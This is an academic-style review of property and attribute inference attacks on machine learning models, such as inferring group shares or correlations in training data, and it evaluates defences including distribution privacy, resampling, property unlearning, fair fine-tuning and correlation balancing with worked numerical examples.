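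Domingo-Ferrer sees no significant privacy risk in property inference. He is responding to European rules that, in his view, treat releasing a trained model as being as risky as releasing its training data. He argues that overestimating the risk is harmful because differential privacy can lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more. His examples of inferred properties are whether a traffic classifier saw Google traffic, whether a network's training images were noisy, and whether an image generator learned mainly from pictures of white men. Such facts may embarrass the company that made the model, but they reveal almost nothing about any particular person.

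He makes an exception for federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a model together without pooling their records. If one participant is a smartphone whose data are its owner's health measurements, a property of that dataset is a property of the owner.

One reply is that companies have secrets too. Suri and Evans mention a fraud detector that could reveal how many transactions a company handles, and Hartmann and colleagues mention a recommender system that could reveal a competitor's best-selling products. Ganju and colleagues showed that a model trained to detect hidden cryptocurrency mining could reveal whether the computers that supplied its data were vulnerable to Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws. An attacker could use that knowledge to break in. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* also treats a dataset's overall properties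 as confidential when they relate to the owner's proprietary information.

These examples show that a dataset's properties can be valuable, but they don't refute Domingo-Ferrer, whose claim is about the privacy of individuals. A bank has good reason to hide the make-up of its customer base even if releasing it would harm no customer.

Hartmann and colleagues come closer to answering him, because their example extends his exception beyond smartphones. Suppose a cancer database holds many records per patient, such as daily measurements of weight and blood pressure. An attacker who wants to know whether his neighbour is in it doesn't have her exact records, but can estimate her typical weight by looking at her. He then plays the usual game with two candidate distributions, one that includes data like hers and one that doesn't. If he wins, he learns that she has cancer.

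They tested the idea with artificial data from up to four parties, each with 512 records. The parties differed only in how noisy one of the two inputs was. If the reported noise levels are variances, the correlation between this input and the label was about 0.76 without the fourth party and 0.71 with it. Their attacks could detect the fourth party's data from a model that used both inputs, and so used a property of the whole dataset to infer who had contributed to it. But the fourth party supplied a quarter of the records, and one patient among thousands would change the correlation far less.

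### Chained attacks

An attacker can also use facts about the whole dataset to improve guesses about individuals. Knowing both group shares and correlations helps more than knowing either alone.

Suppose 30% of people are married and half have high incomes. An attacker who knows only the share of married people will guess that everyone is single and be right 70% of the time. An attacker who knows only that marriage goes with high income may guess that all high earners are married and all low earners are single. If the correlation is 0.3, he will be right only 64% of the time, so he would do better to guess that everyone is single. If it is 0.6, he will be right 77% of the time. The two strategies are equally good at a correlation of about 0.44, and he needs both the share and the correlation to know which is better.

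The attribute inference attack of Creţu and colleagues is a chain of this kind, since it starts from inferred correlations. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* includes a two-step chain that starts from group shares instead.

1. The attacker uses black-box property inference to estimate how common each value of an attribute is in the training data.
2. He uses the estimate to build a balanced dataset, on which he trains a classifier to infer the attribute of a single image from the target network's internal representation of it. This step needs white-box access.

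Attribute inference accuracy rose from 50.0% to 89.4% for a standard image classifier trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

The size of that increase reflects the weakness of the original attack as much as the value of the inferred share. If the attribute had two equally common values, an accuracy of 50.0% is no better than guessing. An attacker with labelled auxiliary data can balance them without knowing anything about the target's training data, so a fairer test would compare the chain with an attack that uses balanced auxiliary data.

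In another chain, the attacker first runs membership inference and then uses the inferred share to adjust the results. Membership inference already worked without this adjustment, and the improvement was much smaller, from 63.1% to 66.9%. Property inference can also be improved by another attack, which uses adversarial examples, images altered slightly to change the classifier's answers. When the attacker queried the classifier with these images, the accuracy of property inference rose from 89% to 96%.

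## Defences that hide group shares

Differential privacy hides neither group shares nor correlations, because removing any one record barely changes them. For example, removing one married high earner from Table B lowers the correlation only from 0.6 to 0.5996.

The guarantee extends to groups of records but weakens as the group grows. If the bound for changing one record is ε, the bound for changing k records is kε. Lowering the share of married people from 50% to 20% in a set of 50,000 means changing 15,000 records. Even with a very strict ε of 0.001, the bound for the whole group would be 15, which lets the probability of a result change by a factor of more than three million.

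The noise added in private training might still hide group shares or correlations by accident. Creţu and colleagues tested this for correlations between inputs by training 1,000 logistic regressions with objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the function that training minimises. At large values of ε, the models were both accurate and vulnerable. As ε fell, both the attack and the models became less accurate, and by the time the attack did no better than guessing without a model, the models were useless.

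Suri and colleagues trained income classifiers with DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on every training step and then adds noise. With ε at 1, the accuracy of their black-box attack on the share of women fell from 82.5% to 69.3%, while the classifiers lost only about one point. But the attacker had trained the shadow models without DP-SGD. When the attacker used it too, the attack's accuracy rose to 86.4%, and at the much stricter ε of 0.12 it reached 91.5%. The first drop therefore came mostly from a mismatch between the shadow models and the real one. Organisations often publish their privacy settings, so an attacker could easily copy them.

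### Definitions that protect facts about a dataset

A formal guarantee for group shares has to compare datasets that differ in the share, not in one record. Pufferfish, a framework by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, makes this possible by letting the data owner choose what to hide. The owner lists the secrets, the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and the distributions θ that might have produced the data. A procedure M that publishes something about a dataset X satisfies the definition if, for every such pair s and s′, every θ and every set T of possible results,

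Pr[M(X) ∈ T | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) ∈ T | s′, θ] + δ

For example, s could be "45% of the customers are married" and s′ "55% are married".

*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) uses this framework to define two kinds of privacy for facts about whole datasets. Dataset attribute privacy protects facts about the records the owner holds. A hospital might use it to hide what fraction of its patients have a disease, even if everyone knows how common the disease is in the population. Distributional attribute privacy protects facts about the population behind the data, such as the kind of customer a company is trying to attract.

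*Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) applies the first definition to advertising statistics, where the secret is the fraction of an audience with a sensitive attribute. It argues that any minimally useful advertising system will reveal something new about its audiences, so the practical aim is to control what it reveals.

Chen and Ohrimenko (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, use a simpler definition, distribution privacy. The owner lists pairs of distributions directly, and for each pair (θ, θ′) the procedure must satisfy

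Pr[M(X) ∈ T | θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) ∈ T | θ′] + δ

This closely matches the game of Suri and Evans, in which the attacker must tell two training distributions apart. If δ is zero and both distributions are equally likely, no attacker can guess correctly with probability above e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 73% for an ε of 1, 55% for 0.2 and 52.5% for 0.1.

### What the guarantee costs in noise

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to add random noise to each published number. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings give a formula for normally distributed noise, which Chen and Ohrimenko extend to several numbers at once. For one number, the variance of the noise is

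σ² = (cΔ/ε)² − V, where c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Δ is the largest difference in the number's expected value between two distributions that the owner wants to make indistinguishable. V is the number's natural variance when the secret is fixed. If the formula gives zero or less, the owner can publish the exact number, because its natural variance already hides the secret. The formula assumes that the number is roughly normally distributed, with the same variance under both distributions.

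Suppose a company wants to publish how many of its 100 customers have high incomes without revealing whether 45 or 55 of them are married. As in Table B, 80% of married people and 20% of single people have high incomes. The expected number of high earners is 47 in the first case and 53 in the second, so Δ is 6, and V is 16. With ε at 1 and δ at 0.001, the company needs to add noise with a standard deviation of about 22, so a true count near 50 could easily be published as 30 or 70.

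The amount of noise needed depends heavily on the correlation between the secret and the published number. If 55% of married people and 45% of single people had high incomes, the correlation would be only 0.1, Δ would be 1 and V would be about 25, so the company would not have to add any noise.

More data doesn't help. With 10,000 customers, Δ grows to 600 and the noise to about 2,270, on a count near 5,000. A differentially private count would need noise of only about 4 at either dataset size. Differential privacy distorts results less as datasets grow because each person has less effect on them, but the effect of a group's share doesn't shrink.

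Chen and Ohrimenko measured how much error these defences add to statistics from the Adult census data. They published five statistics about samples of 100 people: average age, years of education and weekly hours, and the numbers of women and of people who had never married. The secret was whether 45% or 55% of the sample had high incomes. The next table gives the total error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the five statistics. The directional version adds noise only to the combination of statistics that changes with the share of high earners, and counts natural variation as part of the noise required. The last column gives the error when differential privacy is applied to all 100 people as one group.

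| ε | Noise in every statistic | Directional noise | Group differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 177 | 70 | 7,395 |
| 1 | 35 | 13 | 1,540 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 293 |

The new methods add far less error than group differential privacy, which adds a great deal, but they can still be inaccurate. An error of 35, spread evenly across the statistics, is about 16 in each, so the average age could be 16 years out.

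The guarantee is also weak at that noise level. Without any defence, a meta-classifier guessed the share of high earners correctly 75% of the time, and an ε of 1 guarantees only slightly better protection. Chen and Ohrimenko reduced the attack's accuracy to nearly 50% with an ε of 0.1. But the noise is inversely proportional to ε, so the error there should be about 350 for the basic method and roughly 140 for the directional version. Both exceed the maximum possible value of two of the five statistics, which are counts that can't go above 100.

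Distribution privacy could protect a correlation as well as a share, since the owner may list any two distributions, including Tables A and B. In both tables, half the people are married and half have high incomes, so the owner could publish either of those totals without noise. But the number of married high earners is 250 in one table and 400 in the other, and hiding that difference at the same ε and δ would take noise of about 570. Attribute privacy, as written, covers only functions of a single attribute, but Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings say their method extends easily to functions of several. Chen and Ohrimenko tested only shares.

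These methods protect published statistics, and nobody has yet made them work for trained models. The definition would allow it, because M could be a training algorithm. But the owner would have to know how the model's parameters or answers are distributed under each candidate share, which is much harder to work out than the distribution of an average age. If the assumed and true distributions differ by at most λ, on the same logarithmic scale as ε, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + 2λ.

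### Resampling to a chosen share

An owner who knows which share to hide can change it before training. If 70% of the records are of women, the owner can discard some of them or duplicate records of men until the sexes are equally represented. Suri and colleagues compared these methods with flipping a random 20% of the training labels, an idea from Ganju and colleagues. In the next table, "model" is the classifier's accuracy at its own task, and "attack" is the attack's average accuracy in telling a 50% share from other shares. The income and smile attacks target the share of women, and the X-ray attack targets the share of younger children.

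| Defence | Income: model | Income: attack | X-ray: model | X-ray: attack | Smile: model | Smile: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 99.8% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Flipping 20% of labels | 77.3% | 78.9% | 64.3% | 95.7% | 90.0% | 78.3% |
| Discarding records | 77.5% | 56.7% | 65.4% | 59.1% | 90.8% | 53.7% |
| Duplicating records | 77.3% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 60.2% | 90.6% | 53.8% |

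Resampling removed most of the leak and lowered the models' accuracy by about one point at most. Flipping labels barely helped, and flipping 40% of them left the smile classifier only slightly better than random guessing.

These figures are for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. When the attacker discarded records in the same way before training the shadow models, the attack's accuracy on the income classifiers rose from 56.7% to 80.4%, almost the undefended level. It rose from 53.7% to 64.7% on the smile classifiers, but fell to 50% on the X-ray classifiers, for no obvious reason.

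An attacker can probably still infer the original share after the owner balances the groups by discarding records, because the size of the training set depends on that share. If 200 out of 1,000 people are married, balancing leaves 400 records, whereas a dataset that was already balanced keeps all 1,000. A model trained on 400 records makes different mistakes from one trained on 1,000, and an attacker who expects this can look for the difference. The owner could try to prevent this by always training on the same number of records, but that would mean discarding data even when the groups are equal.

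Suri and colleagues also tried an attacker who holds some of the original records and uses membership inference to check how many from each group are still in the training set. This attacker did no better than 57.1% on income and 50.0% on smiles. It reached 65.9% on the X-rays because it knew an unrealistically large part of the training data.

Resampling to hide a group's share can also make a correlation stronger. In Table C, 20% of people are married and the label correlation is 0.3. Randomly discarding 600 of the 800 single people raises the married share to 50%, while the proportion with high incomes stays at 80% among married people and 42.5% among single people. The correlation rises to about 0.38, which makes income a slightly better guide to who is married.

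Some groups may also get worse predictions. After resampling, the precision of the X-ray classifiers (the fraction of their positive predictions that are correct) changed by as much as 20%, rising for some groups and falling for others.

### Unlearning a property

*Lessons Learned* (Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues, 2022) proposes property unlearning, a defence against white-box attacks. Resampling has to happen before training, but property unlearning is meant to remove a group's share from a network that has already been trained. The network's owner first trains a meta-classifier to distinguish two candidate shares, such as 70% men and 50% men, as an attacker would. The owner then adjusts the network's parameters step by step until the meta-classifier can no longer infer the share.

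The method worked very well against the meta-classifier that the owner had used, but not against others trained for the same purpose. To find out why, Stock and colleagues used LIME, a tool that estimates which inputs a classifier relies on. They found that different meta-classifiers rely on different parts of the network, so adjusting the parameters that one uses still leaves evidence that another can use.

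They also plotted the networks' parameters with t-SNE, which places similar items close together in two dimensions, and found further evidence that the share affects parameters throughout the network. They conjecture that no adjustment after training can completely remove this effect without badly damaging the model. This would explain the failure, but the conjecture is based on the attackers and networks they tried.

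Stock and colleagues report a small loss of accuracy when they defend against one attacker, but Suri and colleagues describe the loss as large. They also object that the owner has to train hundreds or thousands of extra models.

An earlier white-box defence from Ganju and colleagues has a similar weakness. In many networks, the owner can multiply all the weights going into a neuron by ten and divide those coming out by ten without changing the network's answers. This disrupts a meta-classifier that relies on weights being a certain size. But an attacker could design one that ignores scale, and the change wouldn't affect a black-box attack.

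### Causal learning and private representations

A model can reveal a group's share because it relies on patterns that differ between groups. Causal learning is meant to avoid such patterns. Hartmann and colleagues used artificial data to test one version, invariant risk minimisation, which trains a model on several datasets collected under different conditions and keeps only relationships that hold in all of them.

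In the sports-shop example, northern customers buy more surfboards in June and southern customers buy more in December. If the shop trains on the two groups as separate sets, the method will detect that the effect of the month reverses between them and will ignore the month. The model then predicts a 20% chance of a purchase in both June and December, whatever the mix of customers, so a competitor can no longer infer the share of each group.

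This defence leaves the shop with a model that can't predict the season for surfboards, and the shop needs to know where its customers live to train it. The defence would also fail if northern customers bought more surfboards all year round, because the overall purchase rate would then depend on the share of northern customers, and a model without location data would have to reflect that rate.

Suri and colleagues tested adversarial training on classifiers of real photos. This training teaches a classifier to ignore small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs, and they hoped it would also make the classifier ignore signals irrelevant to its task. At moderate strength, it raised the attack's accuracy on the smile classifiers from 85.3% to 88.3%. The attack's accuracy fell to 58.9% only when the classifiers' own accuracy dropped from 91.6% to 75.7%. Suri and colleagues suggest that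 a classifier trained this way relies more on features related to its task, and that these can include a person's sex.

Inf2Guard, by Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024), changes the data's representation instead of the finished classifier. It uses information theory to train a network that converts records into a form that should reveal little about the secret but still predict the label. These aims conflict when group membership is correlated with the label. Naidu says Inf2Guard addresses distribution inference, among other attacks, but leaves a comparison with it to future work.

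### Fair fine-tuning

Naidu's own defence uses a fairness condition called equalised odds. A classifier satisfies it if its true positive rate and its false positive rate are each the same in every group. For example, an income classifier must correctly label the same fraction of high earners among women as among men, and must wrongly label the same fraction of low earners as high earners in both groups. The equalised odds gap, Δ_EO, is the difference between the groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger.

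The owner starts with a model trained on one distribution, such as men only. The next step is to continue training on the other distribution, women only, while penalising unfairness. Training minimises

prediction error + λ · Δ_EO

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The owner also mixes in some of the original records, because otherwise the model forgets what it learned about men. Naidu calls this rehearsal and usually adds one original record for every five new ones.

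The main theorem states that the attacker's advantage is at most

Δ_EO · W

where W measures how much the group's share differs between the two distributions D0 and D1. To compute W, the owner takes the difference in the group's share among people with label 1, does the same for label 0, and averages the two sizes, weighted by how common each label is. W is 1 if one distribution contains only men and the other only women.

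The proof has four steps.

1. It treats the attacker's advantage as the difference between two fractions: the people in D0 for whom the model predicts 1, and the people in D1 for whom it does.
2. It splits this difference by true label.
3. Among people with the same label, the fraction is an average of the men's and women's rates, weighted by their shares. If the share of women changes, the average changes by that amount times the difference between the two rates.
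4. The difference between the rates is at most Δ_EO, and adding up the labels gives the bound.

Suppose a classifier recognises 70% of male and 60% of female high earners, and wrongly labels 20% of male and 15% of female low earners as high earners. Δ_EO is then 0.10. If women make up 50% of each income bracket in one population and 20% in the other, W is 0.3 and the bound is 0.03. Among high earners, the classifier predicts a high income for 65% in the first population and 68% in the second, a difference equal to the bound.

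### What the proof assumes

In Suri and Evans's game, the attacker has to tell apart two models trained on different data, but the first step of the proof compares one model's predictions for two populations. A small difference between those predictions doesn't make two models hard to tell apart. Suppose a model trained on data that is 50% women recognises 65% of high earners of either sex, and one trained on data that is 20% women recognises 70% of either sex. Each model's true positive rate is the same for both sexes, as equalised odds requires, and its false positive rate could be too. The bound would then be zero, yet an attacker with enough labelled records could easily tell which model was which.

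The second step assumes that both populations have the same proportion of high earners. On the Adult data, a classifier that made no mistakes would have a Δ_EO of zero, but it would still predict a high income for 30% of an all-male population and 11% of an all-female one. Naidu acknowledges a similar problem for the model's accuracy. Even under perfect equalised odds, accuracy differs between the populations by

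(π1 − π0) · (TPR + FPR − 1)

where π0 and π1 are the proportions of people with label 1, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

The theorem therefore correctly describes how one model behaves on two populations with equal label rates, but it does not limit what an attacker can learn about the training data.

### What the experiments measured

Naidu also doesn't report how often an attacker guesses correctly. The experiments measure how much a model's accuracy differs between the two groups, the clue that Suri and Evans's loss test uses. In each row of the next table, the original model was trained only on the first group. The figures are averages over ten runs, in percentage points.

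| Task | Groups | Accuracy gap before | Accuracy gap after | Δ_EO before | Δ_EO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Men, women | 14.3 | 2.5 | 78.0 | 4.3 |
| Income | White, non-white | 15.3 | 3.7 | 78.6 | 5.5 |
| Reoffending | African-American, Caucasian | 2.0 | 3.4 | 37.5 | 15.4 |
| Creditworthiness | Men, women | 14.0 | 6.0 | 28.8 | 17.3 |
| Age from a photo | White, non-white | 7.1 | 5.5 | 17.7 | 15.5 |
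| Occupation from a biography | Men, women | 5.2 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Passing the bar exam | Men, women | 74.3 | 8.8 | 99.9 | 11.8 |
| Passing the bar exam | White, non-white | 49.8 | 25.2 | 99.9 | 68.7 |

The defence narrowed the accuracy gap in seven of the eight cases, but it also lowered the income classifiers' accuracy on the original group, from 79.6% to 75.7% in the experiment on sex and from 79.7% to 71.1% in the one on race. Differentially private training had almost no effect by comparison. The gap between men and women on the income task stayed at 13 to 14 points for every ε from 1 to 5.

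Most of the improvement comes from the added data. Without the fairness penalty, this data cut the gap between men and women on the income task from 14.3 to 4.2 points, and the penalty removed only another 1.7. A model trained only on data from men performs badly on women, and adding data from women fixes most of that. This weakens Naidu's argument that the equalised odds constraint drives the defence.

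Raising the penalty weight λ from 1 to 5 reduced Δ_EO to 1.3 points but widened the accuracy gap to 10.8 points, well above what the bound would allow if it applied to accuracy. Leaving out rehearsal widened the gap to 23 points, because the model lost its ability to classify men.

The defence also has only a small accuracy gap to close in more realistic cases. When Naidu varied the proportion of men in the original data from 50% to 90%, the gap was never more than 1.6 points, even without the defence. By Naidu's 10-point threshold, such models don't leak, but the black-box attack of Suri and colleagues could tell 50% women from 20% women in census data about 90% of the time. The loss test is therefore too weak to show that the share is safe. Naidu didn't test the defence against that attack or against a meta-classifier, but expects equalised odds to weaken meta-classifiers too, because they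 exploit differences in how a model treats the groups. The two models that recognise 65% and 70% of high earners show why equalised odds may not be enough.

Fine-tuning also changes what the attacker can try to infer, from whether women were missing from the training data to which sex came first, because the released model has been trained on data from both. A convincing test would train some models on men first and others on women first, fine-tune each on the other sex, and check whether an attacker can tell which is which.

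To use the defence, an owner needs labelled records from the other group and must know which attribute an attacker will target. If that group has few records, they may not be enough. In the bar exam data, where white students outnumbered non-white students by more than five to one, the gap between them stayed at 25 points. Naidu warns that the guarantee doesn't cover white-box attacks, leaks through confidence scores, or attributes left out of the penalty. Chang and Shokri, whom Naidu cites, had earlier found that fairness constraints can also make membership inference easier.

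Equalised odds doesn't hide the label correlation either. A classifier that predicted every income in Table B correctly would satisfy equalised odds, and its predictions would have the same correlation of 0.6 with marital status as the labels.

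## Defences that lower or balance the correlation

An owner can make all groups equally exposed so that an attacker can't pick out the most exposed ones. The balanced correlation defence of Kabir and colleagues does this by changing the training data. The owner knows everyone's sensitive attribute, so it can calculate each group's label correlation directly.

1. The owner divides the records into groups, for example by sex or by state, and finds the group with the weakest label correlation.
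2. From every other group, it draws a subset of records with the same correlation as the weakest group.
3. It trains a new model on the weakest group and these subsets.

The owner mostly discards people who fit the pattern, such as married high earners and single low earners. Suppose half of a group are married and half have high incomes. To lower the correlation from c to c′ without changing either share, the owner can keep at most a fraction

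(1 − c) / (1 − c′)

of the group's records.

The next table shows the percentage-point gap in attack accuracy between the most and least exposed groups for the attribute inference attacks CSMIA and LOMIA. Where it gives two model accuracies, they are for men and women.

| Groups | CSMIA gap, before and after | LOMIA gap, before and after | Model accuracy before | Model accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
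| Census, men and women | 12.5 → 2.1 | 15.0 → 3.6 | 73.2%, 78.2% | 73.9%, 77.9% |
| Census, 51 states | 22.9 → 10.9 | 26.8 → 7.6 | 73.2% | 74.0% |
| Texas, men and women | 12.1 → 0.9 | 14.5 → 2.5 | 72.5%, 74.1% | 74.7%, 74.4% |
| Texas, 10 groups of patients | 17.3 → 7.3 | 20.5 → 4.3 | 75.1% | 75.2% |

Simple arithmetic explains most of the result for men and women in the census data. In a related test, Kabir and colleagues set the size of the correlation to 0.4 for men and 0.1 for women. If they used the same values here, the label rule ("married" for every high earner, "single" for every low earner) would be right for 70% of men and 55% of women. Lowering the men's correlation to 0.1 closes this 15-point gap and leaves two thirds of the men in the training data. Kabir and colleagues report keeping 66.67% of the training data. If there were as many women as men, either they also discarded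 some women or the figure refers only to the men.

The Texas result for men and women is harder to interpret. Kabir and colleagues name sex as the sensitive attribute in the Texas data, but sex does not vary within either group, so the attack must have had another target here.

### What balancing leaves exposed

The defence equalises exposure across groups but doesn't remove it. If the weakest correlation in any group is 0.4, the label rule will still be right for 70% of people in every balanced group.

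Equal correlations don't guarantee equal exposure, because an uneven group share can also expose people. This problem could not arise in the census and Texas tests, where half the people had each value of the sensitive attribute.

The results for the 51 states show that something besides the correlation affects the attack's accuracy. If the states had the same correlations as in the ranking experiment, the weakest was zero, and balancing should have reduced the label rule's accuracy to 50% in every state. But CSMIA was still right for 62.9% of people in the most exposed state, down from 73.8% before balancing, and for about 52% in the least exposed. Chance alone would probably not raise the highest accuracy among 51 states much above 55%. The model may have memorised some records, or marriage may still have been linked to income among people of similar age or schooling. Kabir and colleagues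 call the remaining gap negligible in their guide to the experiments, which is fair for men and women but not for the states.

A balanced group can also contain exposed subgroups. Suppose men work in two equally large occupations, and in each, half the men are married and half have high incomes. If the correlation between being married and having a high income is 0.6 in the first occupation and −0.2 in the second, it is 0.2 for all men. If it is also 0.2 for women, balancing by sex changes nothing, yet the label rule is right for 80% of men in the first occupation. The owner would have to balance by occupation instead. Kabir and colleagues argue that balancing one attribute is unlikely to make groups defined by another more exposed, but they don't test this.

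They also offer no formal guarantee, arguing that any limit for a neural network would rely on rough approximations and that strategies vary between attackers.

In their follow-up, Kabir, Sultana and colleagues move from groups to individual records. They introduce VESL, a defence that builds several balanced subsets of the training data, each with a chosen mix of vulnerable and less vulnerable records. They report that it reduces the accuracy of attribute inference to that of imputation, which doesn't use the model. That is a sensible target, because no change to a model can stop an attacker from guessing without it.

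### What balancing costs

The accuracy figures may not show how much accuracy a real company would lose by balancing. Balancing seemed to cause no loss in the experiments, and accuracy for men in the Texas data rose by two points. But in their general set-up, Kabir and colleagues choose the correlations in the training data, then test the model on a random sample of the remaining records, which needn't have those correlations. A bank whose customers have a strong correlation would test its model on records that have it too.

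For such a bank, lowering the correlation may make the model's confidence scores less accurate. In Table B, 80% of married people have high incomes. Suppose the bank lowers the correlation from 0.6 to 0.2, so that only 60% of married people in the training data have high incomes. A model that uses only marital status would still predict a high income for every married customer and be right 80% of the time. But its confidence would be 60% when it should be 80%, which matters if the bank uses the scores to set interest rates. If the bank lowered the correlation to zero, this model would do no better than guessing.

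### Penalising what the model reveals

An owner can keep all the records and change how the model learns from them instead. Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + λ · I(X; Ŷ)

Here X is the input record and Ŷ is the model's prediction. I(X; Ŷ) is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if they are independent. A larger λ gives more protection.

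Mutual information is hard to calculate for a neural network, so Wang and colleagues limit how much information one of its internal layers holds about the input record. The prediction depends on the record only through that layer, so it can't reveal more about the record than the layer does. Kabir, Sultana and colleagues describe a variant that defends against attribute inference, in which the owner penalises only what the layer reveals about the sensitive attribute.

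Defences of this kind tend to reduce accuracy. Predictions independent of the inputs would reveal nothing but would be useless. In every test by Wang and colleagues, more accurate models were more vulnerable, whichever defence they had. The defence still gave a better trade-off between accuracy and protection than differential privacy. Penalising only information about the sensitive attribute is less drastic, but if that attribute is marital status, the network may also have to suppress age and number of children, because they help to reveal it.

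Kabir and colleagues tested the method on census data with correlations of −0.4 for men and −0.1 for women. It narrowed the gap in attack accuracy only when the penalty was strong enough to make the model much less accurate. They then tried a group-aware version, which applies the penalty only to records from the more exposed group, here the men. Against CSMIA, this narrowed the gap somewhat without making the model much less accurate, but closing it completely still reduced the model's accuracy considerably. Against LOMIA, narrowing the gap at all greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

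They also cite results from Dibbo and colleagues as evidence that the original method may even widen the gap. One possible reason is that marital status is a more useful predictor for men than for women. A moderate penalty could therefore stop the model from relying on marital status for women but not for men. CSMIA would then do no better than chance on women but still be right for 70% of men, so the gap would grow from 15 points to 20.

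LOMIA may be harder to stop because the attacker needs only the direction of the correlation. Once he knows that the model associates marriage with high income, he can apply the label rule to everyone. His accuracy then depends on the correlation among the people he attacks, which a penalty on the model doesn't change.

Wang and colleagues also use a game much like the choice between Tables A and B to explain why differential privacy doesn't solve the problem. The attacker must tell whether the owner trained a model on real records or on records whose sensitive attribute is independent of everything else. According to their theorem, an attribute inference attacker's advantage can't exceed that of the best attacker in this game. This bound can be true only of the advantage the model adds, because the label rule works without the model. The two training sets would usually differ in all n records,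 so limiting the attack would require an ε far smaller than 1/n, which would make the model useless.

### Do fairness constraints protect the attribute?

Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about fairness constraints. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, found that the constraints can reduce attribute inference to guessing, while Kabir and colleagues found that the constraints barely narrow the gap between groups.

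Aalmoes and colleagues study an attacker who sees only the model's prediction for a person. He has auxiliary data from the same distribution, which he uses to learn how predictions relate to sex or race. Their main fairness condition is demographic parity, under which the model predicts each label equally often in every group. They prove that an attacker who sees only predicted labels can be right at most

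½ · (1 + parity gap)

of the time, where the parity gap is the difference between the groups in how often the model predicts a given label. Accuracy here is the average of the attacker's success rates in the two groups, so a lopsided group share doesn't help him.

Suppose a model predicts a high income for 26% of men and 8% of women. If the attacker guesses "man" for every predicted high earner and "woman" for everyone else, the guess is correct for 26% of men and 92% of women, an average of 59%. The formula gives the same figure for a parity gap of 18 points, and a limit of 50% when there is no gap.

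In their experiments, enforcing demographic parity reduced the attack's accuracy to roughly 50%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy by 15% on census data and 5% on medical records. Adversarial debiasing trains a model to defeat a second network that tries to infer the sensitive attribute from the model's scores. It had a similar effect on an attacker with access to confidence scores, who without this defence inferred sex correctly 68% of the time on the census data. Both defences still worked when the attacker's auxiliary data came from a different US state.

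Kabir and colleagues instead used equalised odds, the condition behind Naidu's fair fine-tuning. On the census data, the constraint reduced the gap in attack accuracy between men and women only from 12.5 to 11.5 points for CSMIA and from 15.0 to 11.9 for LOMIA. Model accuracy fell from 73% to 71% for men and from 78% to 70% for women.

These results are compatible because the attackers know different things. Kabir and colleagues' attacker knows each person's true income bracket, so he can apply the label rule regardless of what the model predicts. Aalmoes and colleagues' attacker has to rely on the prediction, so a constraint on predictions can leave him without any useful information. He also couldn't have used CSMIA, because Aalmoes and colleagues left race and sex out of the model's inputs.

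The constraints also covered different attributes. Aalmoes and colleagues equalised predictions across the attribute the attacker wanted to infer, whereas Kabir and colleagues report equalised odds between men and women, while their attacker wanted to infer marital status. A model can make errors equally often for men and women and still rely heavily on marriage to predict income. In their 51-state experiment, Kabir and colleagues found no relation between the model's accuracy in a state and the attack's accuracy there, so there is little reason to expect equalising one to equalise the other.

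Even if Kabir and colleagues had applied equalised odds to marital status, it would protect less than demographic parity does. Aalmoes and colleagues show that equalised odds reduces their attack to guessing only if the label is independent of the sensitive attribute or the model is useless. For Table B, their proof implies an attack accuracy of

½ · (1 + 0.6 · (TPR − FPR))

where TPR and FPR are the model's true and false positive rates. With rates of 80% and 20% for both married and single people, the attacker is right 68% of the time. With a perfect model, he is right 80% of the time, the same as someone who knows the true incomes.

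Kabir and colleagues took their fairness baseline from work on membership inference. In *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) had concluded that fairness can prevent unequal risk only against limited classes of attackers.

An attacker with white-box access can also get around a fairness constraint. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, trained smile classifiers on celebrity photos and tried to infer each person's sex. Fairness training lowered the accuracy of their black-box attack from 56.5% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. The accuracy of a white-box attack, which used the network's internal features, fell only from 83.4% to 82.9%, so the network still represented a person's sex even though its predictions no longer revealed it.

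Tian and colleagues also found that an attacker does better with answers from both the original model and the fairer one, because fairness training changes the scores of different groups differently. An attacker could get both by querying an online service before and after an update. The balanced correlation defence may have a similar weakness. If the bank balances its data only after releasing a model, an attacker who saved the old model's answers can still use them to rank the groups.

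### Which attackers balancing misleads

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and marriage is more closely linked to income among the men. The bank balances the correlation by discarding the records of 250 married men with high incomes and 250 single men with low incomes.

| Group | Married, high | Married, low | Single, high | Single, low | Total | Share married | Label correlation |
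|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, before | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.6 |
| Men, after | 150 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 500 | 50% | 0.2 |
| Women | 300 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.2 |

An attacker who uses the new model to compare men with women should find them about equally exposed, so he no longer learns that he should attack the men. If he estimates the correlation for everyone, the best answer he can get is 0.2, although the correlation in the bank's full records was 0.4.

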